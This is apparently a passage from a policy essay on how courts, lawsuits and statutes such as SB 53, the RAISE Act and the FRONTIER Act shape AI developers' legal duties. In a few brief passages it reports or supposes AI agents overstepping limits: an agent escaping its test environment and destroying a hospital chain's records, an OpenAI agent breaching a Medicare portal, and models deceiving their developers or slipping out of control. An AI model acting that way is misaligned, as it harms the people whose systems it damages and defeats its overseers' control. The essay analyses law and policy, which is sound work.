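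Jurisdiction is a more practical difficulty. Shell had its head office in The Hague when Milieudefensie sued, but the leading AI developers are mostly American. A European group might therefore prefer to sue its own government for failing to protect people from AI. An EU government would answer that the AI Act already regulates the most capable models, and the group would need evidence that the Act's protection is clearly inadequate.

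### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

Company and charity law avoids some of these problems because a case can rest on what a company has promised to do, without anyone having to forecast a disaster. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. OpenAI later wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. To do so, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

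Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan, on conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

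The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke these terms, so they are among the most specific safety commitments that anyone can enforce against an American frontier developer. But the terms mainly set who makes decisions. The committee must have the power to stop a dangerous release, but nothing obliges it to use that power, and a member of the public who thinks it should have done so has no legal claim.

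### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose himself, alleging that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered an early trial.

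In May 2026 an advisory jury in California found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The case lasted about two years and produced no decision on whether OpenAI's founding purpose limits what it may build or release. The attorneys general had obtained binding conditions without a trial, because OpenAI needed their cooperation.

Other safety commitments are enforceable too, though seldom by the people whom a disaster would hurt.

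| Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic must weigh a public benefit | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, under a California law of 2025 | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
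| Developers must reduce systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, and possibly consumer groups |
| Voluntary promises, such as OpenAI's training pause | Nobody directly, but a state can sue if the promise was deceptive |

The California law comes closest to an enforceable safety standard that applies to several American developers at once. It turns a company's published policy into a legal obligation, so the attorney general could act before anyone is hurt. But the company still writes the policy, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

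## How are courts used to block or delay AI rules?

AI developers can sue too, and they usually find it easier to get into court than people who fear a disaster, because a statute with a start date and a fine gives a company a definite injury to claim before anyone has enforced it. xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the chatbot Grok, has sued at least three states over AI laws since December 2025. It does not seem to have won a contested ruling against any of them, but one of the laws no longer exists.

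### xAI against Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. The law required developers and the companies that used their systems to disclose information, report problems and take steps to prevent discrimination, according to the Justice Department (2026). Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

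xAI asked a federal court to block the law on 9 April 2026, less than twelve weeks before it was due to take effect. The company made four constitutional claims, which the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out. One was that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", in words quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI also claimed that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders, that key terms were too vague to follow, and that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

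The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Washington had never before asked a court to strike down a state's AI law, according to LawFuel. The department relied only on equal protection. Under the Colorado law, a developer could be liable if its system disadvantaged one group, even unintentionally. The department argued that this would force developers to distort their models' output, and so to discriminate themselves. It also objected to the law's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

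Three days later a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause, citing the rewrite legislators were preparing, so the judge did not have to decide whether xAI was right, according to LexBlog. Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, and passed it 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

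Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators left out the bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

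Legislators would probably have repealed the law and made most of the changes without the lawsuit. Polis had asked for changes since signing the original in 2024, legislators had already postponed it in August 2025, and a working group published a draft amendment three weeks before xAI sued. Polis had also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to the privacy group EPIC. The pause mainly removed the risk that the old law would take effect on 30 June if legislators again failed to agree on a new one.

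According to HR Dive, xAI had 28 days after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules to amend its complaint or ask for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in October and that xAI's lawsuit was continuing while the attorney general prepared rules. No judge seems to have decided whether a state can require an AI developer to prevent discrimination.

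### The federal task force

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Its job is to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy, as the law firm BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. The task force was set up on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department was supposed to flag "onerous" state laws for it by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

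An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The federal government has to challenge a specific law in court and persuade a judge to block it, which can take a long time (JD Supra, *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). In Colorado, the government joined a suit that xAI had started. In August, it backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

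Minnesota bans AI technology that adds realistic nudity to people's pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect, arguing that the law restricted too much lawful speech. The judge refused a temporary order that week and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited so long, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls the law too broad, so a company that sued promptly might do better.

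xAI's earliest suit was over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A judge refused an injunction there too, and xAI's appeal was pending in April, according to Jenner & Block.

The threat of federal lawsuits has not stopped states from proposing AI laws. By June they had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Legislators may still have weakened some bills to avoid a lawsuit, which a count of bills would not show.

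The Justice Department has also tried to end a case against a developer. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it was powering a data centre in Mississippi with dozens of gas turbines that had no permit. In June the department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the economy and the military needed the data centre (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In October it asked the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, arguing that enforcing federal law is the executive's job, according to *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

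The Clean Air Act expressly lets private citizens sue polluters, but this dispute could also matter for AI safety. If the department's argument succeeded, the government could end any case it disliked under a federal AI law, even if Congress had given citizens a similar right to sue.

### Free-speech suits by trade groups

Trade groups use the First Amendment to stop a statute before anyone has applied it, whereas Character Technologies used it to defend itself after a death. The trade groups have had more success than xAI. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, challenged a 2022 California law on websites and apps that children are likely to use. The law required companies to write a report, before launching a new feature, on whether it could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this duty probably violated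 the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions on harmful content and act as censors for the state.

A few weeks later, the same court sided with the social network X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. California settled and gave up those requirements.

These rulings put AI safety laws at risk, because many of those laws also rely on written risk assessments. A developer could argue that California's 2025 law on safety frameworks forces it to express views about its own models. The state could make a good case that whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a question about a dangerous capability and has little to do with controversial opinions. But a law that required developers to assess "harmful" chatbot conversations would be much more like the one NetChoice challenged.

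The US Supreme Court made such challenges harder in July 2024, in a case that NetChoice brought over social media laws in Florida and Texas. A challenger who wants a whole law struck down on free-speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In 2025 the appeals court relied on this standard when it let most of a California law on "addictive" feeds for children stand. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered in the 2024 case whether a platform's decisions still count as its own expression if it leaves them to an AI model. The Court has not answered that question, which matters for efforts to regulate what chatbots say.

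### An injunction in seventeen days

Courts can act very quickly when companies ask them to undo a recent government action against them. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

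Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the loss of a constitutional right is itself irreparable harm, and Anthropic had unrebutted evidence that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Much of the other evidence was the government's own posts and memos. By comparison, Florida's request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI was still undecided after about seven weeks, and Florida has to persuade a judge about what future models might do.

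Lin's injunction left the department free to choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had not first given the company a chance to respond.

But Hegseth had also used a second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation but agreed that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

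The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

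On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request because they have reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two courts applied different statutes, so both decisions can stand. For now, a developer can't be sure whether the government may exclude it for refusing certain uses on safety grounds.

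### What Congress could take away

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly in a statute. Judges can also infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws.

A federal AI law could displace state statutes and still leave people free to sue under state tort law, depending on its wording. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed a widower to sue the maker of a boat engine whose propeller had killed his wife. Federal law stopped states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court held that this phrase did not cover his claim for damages. In 2008 the Court ruled against a patient who had sued over a heart catheter that burst. Federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices, and the Court held that a duty under tort law was a requirement, so he could not sue over a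 design that the federal regulator had approved.

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would very likely stop California from enforcing its law on safety frameworks during that time. Negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so the families suing OpenAI could probably continue their cases unless the final text defined "laws" to include duties created by courts.

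The suits by Florida and eight other states fall in between. They rely partly on general consumer protection statutes, but the states also want judges to restrict how OpenAI develops models. OpenAI could argue that a general statute used this way targets development. A judge might then let the states seek penalties for deceptive advertising but refuse to limit training.

In October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would give judges a direct say over frontier models, but imminence is hard to prove, and plaintiffs who fear future harm have often failed similar tests. The draft would also override some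 state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it, so the bill's effect on tort claims is still unclear.

### Who has gained so far?

Delay usually helps whoever prefers things as they are. In most disputes over new rules, this gives developers an advantage, even if they eventually lose. They don't have to comply with a state law while it is on hold, and they can often keep selling the same product while an injury case drags on. Anthropic, by contrast, needed the court to act quickly because the government had changed its position overnight.

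But developers have had difficulty getting that delay from a judge. xAI failed to get an injunction in California or Minnesota, and it got a pause in Colorado because the state agreed to one. The trade groups' victories are better evidence that litigation can weaken a regulation, though they mostly concern social media. The federal government has sided with xAI in the Colorado, Minnesota and Mississippi cases, but that is little evidence of how it would treat other companies.

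The evidence is thinnest on rules that never reached a court. A legislator who expects a lawsuit may drop a duty from a bill, and an attorney general with few lawyers may decide not to enforce one, but neither decision would appear in a list of cases. Researchers could look for dropped duties by comparing early drafts of state AI bills with the final versions and asking the drafters why they made the changes. Colorado would be a good place to start, since its legislators had reasons to rewrite their law both before and after xAI sued.

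## Is court-made law likely to define the duties of frontier AI developers, and what would follow?

The history of EU data protection suggests six conditions under which judges end up writing many of an industry's rules. The table scores these conditions for duties about training data, protecting users and preventing catastrophes. Each pair of scores lists the EU first and the United States second. The scores are rough judgements about the law in early December 2026.

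| Condition | EU data protection | Training data (EU / US) | Protection of users (EU / US) | Prevention of catastrophe (EU / US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute or right that outsiders can invoke | Yes | Yes / partly | Partly / yes | Partly / partly |
| Standing without proof of harm | Yes | Yes / partly | Partly / partly | Partly / partly |
| A committed repeat litigant | Yes | Yes / yes | Partly / yes | No / partly |
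| A top court that must answer | Yes | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| A remedy that bites | Yes, slowly | Yes / yes | Partly / yes | Partly / no |
| Harms that claimants can see | Mostly | Partly / partly | Yes / yes | No / no |

These conditions come from one field where courts had unusual influence, so some of them may not be necessary. For example, American judges in one state after another adopted the duty that Buick owed Donald MacPherson without any top court requiring it, although that took decades.

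Litigation over training data looks most like data protection litigation, especially in the EU, where the GDPR applies whenever a training set contains information about identifiable people. Copyright covers most of the text, music and pictures. noyb and GEMA both sue repeatedly, and a national judge can get a binding answer from the Court of Justice. But developers rarely publish what is in their datasets, so a claimant may learn that their material was used only when a model reproduces something recognisable. American authors and publishers are just as persistent, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a serious remedy. However, Congress has never passed a general privacy statute, so an American whose old posts went into a model has far fewer grounds to sue than a European.

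American plaintiffs currently have better tools for protecting users than European plaintiffs do. Negligence law covers physical injuries, and both experienced lawyers and state attorneys general are already suing. But no single court can decide for the whole country whether developers owe a duty, because each state's highest court would have to accept one separately. In the EU, the Court of Justice can interpret the new product liability rules for all 27 countries, but those rules are only now taking effect, and European courts usually award much less money.

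Courts in both the EU and the United States are least likely to define a duty to prevent catastrophes. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty, and the EU's courts can interpret it, but almost nobody except the Commission can enforce it. In the United States, nine states and four non-profit organisations have asked judges to limit AI development, but they have no statutory safety standard to enforce. California's attorney general can enforce the state's law on safety frameworks, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic was earning every half hour at the end of March.

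The biggest obstacle is probably that the harm is invisible. Mario Costeja González found the auction notices by searching for his own name, but someone a future model might kill has nothing comparable to find. Even the Australian government did not know for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal.

### What courts will probably decide, and when

The Court of Justice is very likely to give AI developers their first EU-wide copyright rule in 2027, when it decides *Like Company*. The rule may cover only a chatbot's answers, because the Advocate General advised the judges to leave training aside. A ruling on training would probably need another reference, most obviously from the Munich court hearing OpenAI's appeal, and is more realistic in 2028 or 2029. In the United States, a federal appeals court has perhaps a 75% chance of deciding by the end of 2028 whether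 training a general-purpose model on copyrighted works is fair use. Licensing deals are the main thing that could prevent this, because they would remove the plaintiffs who can afford to appeal. EU legislators could settle part of the data protection question before the courts do, by adopting the Digital Omnibus article on AI training.

There is perhaps a 60% chance that at least one large American state will have a binding duty to protect chatbot users by the end of 2029. The duty would probably require something like reasonable age checks, or a design that doesn't encourage a suicidal user to keep talking. The chance would fall sharply if OpenAI settled the California cases or an appeals court held that Section 230 protects chatbots. An EU-wide ruling on product liability would take longer. If a chatbot released in January 2027 injured someone that summer, the case might spend a year or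 two in a national court and 17 months at the EU Court of Justice, so the ruling would come in about 2030.

Unless legislators act or a disaster happens first, there is only about a 10% chance that by the end of 2030 an appeals court in the United States or a top court in Europe will tell developers what they must do to prevent a catastrophe. A General Court judgment on the AI Act is much more likely, but it would probably concern how much evidence the Commission needs. The 10% estimate would rise considerably if the Court of Justice let consumer groups enforce the Act's duties on systemic risk, or if an injunction in the Florida or San Francisco cases survived an appeal.

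Congress could change this forecast more than any court. In September, senators were reportedly discussing a "duty of care" to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The legislation might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It could also let the government block an unsafe model, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators had not yet published a text.

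Such a general duty would leave a lot for judges to work out, as the GDPR did. But on the terms reported so far, only developers have an express right to go to court, so judges would mostly hear arguments that the government had asked for too much.

### What rules made this way would be like

If courts make the rules, developers will probably spend most on preventing harms that existing law recognises, such as copying and injuries to teenagers. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that election interference and damage to the information environment are hard to frame as an injury someone can sue over. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. Developers could therefore have the weakest legal duty to prevent the largest harms.

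Court-made rules would also lag behind the products. The first California cases against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which the company has already retired from ChatGPT, so an appeals court may end up defining reasonable design for a chatbot that nobody has used for years. The ruling would still be useful if it covered features that newer models share, such as a memory for intimate details, but developers could easily design around a narrow one.

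Different courts would also require different things. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that courts and states lack the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear standards, and that dozens of state laws would burden small developers most. That burden matters less for frontier developers, which can afford the lawyers. Because they sell much the same model everywhere, the strictest court may in practice set the rule for all of them. That depends on how hard it is for a developer to treat one place differently. OpenAI, for example, could probably move its servers out of Germany more easily than it could train a separate model for German users.

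The effect of a lawsuit also depends on what the plaintiff wants. GEMA wants licences, so its victories are likely to make training more expensive without making models safer. The families suing OpenAI want safer products as well as money, but a large enough offer may persuade them to settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlements, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on judges to state the law. Settlements with attorneys general are more useful, because other companies can often read the terms.

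Court-made rules also have the advantage that companies would find it harder to lobby many judges in different states than one central agency. But as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, industries have often persuaded legislators to restrict tort claims. Judges are not fully insulated from politics either, since the Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side on fair use.

Litigation can also reveal documents that safety laws keep secret. Under California's law, developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. A plaintiff could still ask the company for the underlying documents in discovery.

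The third advantage is flexibility. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules written in advance cannot reliably account for harms that appear only once people use a system. Under negligence law, a jury can ask after the harm has occurred what a reasonable developer would have done about a danger no legislator foresaw. California's law, by contrast, covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

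### Safety statutes as evidence of reasonable care

Legislators can give courts more exact duties to apply than "reasonable care". California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are nearly identical in most respects. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Legislators in both states wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but did not define that term.

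Neither statute lets an injured person sue for a violation. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. SB 53 does let employees whose job involves managing safety risks sue if the developer punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Such an employment case could reveal a good deal about safety at the developer.

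Both statutes leave other legal claims intact, so a violation could still matter in a negligence case. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a new agent can escape its test environment before using the agent widely inside the company. Staff skip the test, and the agent escapes and destroys a hospital chain's records. In a negligence suit, the hospitals could use the framework to show that the developer had foreseen the danger and thought the test practical. Other developers' frameworks might show that such tests are normal.

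Skipping the test would also violate SB 53. In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. The developer could reply that legislators were worried about losses above $1 billion, and that this loss was far smaller. The hospitals would still have to prove causation. For the families suing OpenAI, the size threshold is a more serious obstacle, because one person's suicide is not a catastrophic risk under either statute.

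New York plaintiffs would probably find it harder to use a violation of the RAISE Act to prove negligence. A developer could argue that this amounts to the private right of action that legislators refused to create. The Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. California's highest court, by contrast, has allowed unfair competition claims based on statutes that gave the plaintiff no right to sue. A plaintiff who had lost money could try to base such a claim on SB 53. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, also thinks consumers could use developers' published disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices.

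The developer can use the same documents in its defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, by default, following the relevant rules is good evidence of reasonable care but does not give a company immunity. A vague framework is therefore the safest to publish, because it is easy to follow and gives plaintiffs little to quote. This may be why New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in California's version.

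Jurors would still struggle to judge whether a model's behaviour was reasonable. Yao suggests asking instead whether the developer built specific safeguards into an agent, such as a check that its plan respects the limits the user set. Jurors could answer that question much more easily, but a developer might build the listed safeguards and neglect everything else.

### Safe harbours, auditors and faster procedures

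A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, shows how weak the conditions can be. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, or by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. It would then be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, and not if it was merely negligent.

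California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it, would have offered protection to developers that met standards set by a third party. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, considers a similar arrangement in which only companies that follow industry best practice are safe from lawsuits. Developers would then know what they had to do, whereas they might wait years to learn this from court rulings. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection would give companies less reason to go beyond the standard, at a time when nobody knows enough about AI safety to set one.

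A narrower safe harbour would be better. Legislators could make a developer's own safety tests count as evidence of care if it promptly reports the results. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a more general form of this. Injured people could still sue, and the rule would weaken the incentive not to look for dangers, which is Ramakrishnan's greatest concern about liability.

Illinois did pass a different law in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must describe each deviation from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the requirement, but plaintiffs would get an outsider's account of what the company failed to do without first winning a discovery dispute. The audits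 will check whether companies follow their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A developer with low standards could therefore pass every year.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July by Republican U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, would go further by having licensed organisations judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Learned Hand's comparison of costs and risks, but experts would apply it before an accident. Auditors would have a strong incentive to be careful because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. However, AI Frontiers doubts that there are enough qualified auditors.

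The bill also has the fastest procedure of any proposal here. If the commerce secretary thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could stop its development or use for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. If the developer sued, a federal court in Washington would have ten days to set a schedule, and the order would normally stay in force meanwhile. The government could enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, which is the hardest part of most attempts to stop a danger in advance. But only the government could start the process, so a non-profit group that thought the secretary was ignoring a danger could not use it.

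The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. This would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the bill exempts generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. Plaintiffs could then use the federal frameworks as evidence instead of the state ones.

### Courts first or regulation first?

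The best argument for relying on courts is that they are available now. A plaintiff can sue without waiting for Congress to agree on a bill or persuading a regulator that may be short of staff or close to the industry. Ball notes that judges, juries and legal scholars built American strict liability mostly without a vote by legislators. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developers, who know their models best, and gives a company reason to reduce risk even when it already complies with every regulation. Gabriel Weil would add that legislators don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. On this view, regulation written today would protect people from the risks of older models and give developers an excuse when something new went wrong.

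Supporters of ex ante regulation reply that compensation is no use if nobody is left to receive it or there is no money to pay it. Ball himself thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability influences a company only through its own estimate of the risk, so the developer that most underestimates the risk will be the quickest to release its model. A regulator can require the same test of every developer, including those that think their models are safe. It can also act on a danger before anyone is hurt and order a company to look for dangers it would prefer not to find.

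Much of this disagreement depends on whether small accidents will happen before large ones. If they do, courts can learn from them, and developers will have paid for some mistakes before the worst one becomes possible. Small accidents happened in 2026, at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal, but the victims had few legal claims, and no court has ordered OpenAI to pay for either breach. This favours regulation over litigation for catastrophes. The case for courts is much stronger where victims can prove an ordinary injury, as chatbot users often can.

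In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help courts define developers' duties only if plaintiffs knew what had happened. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model generally must report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.
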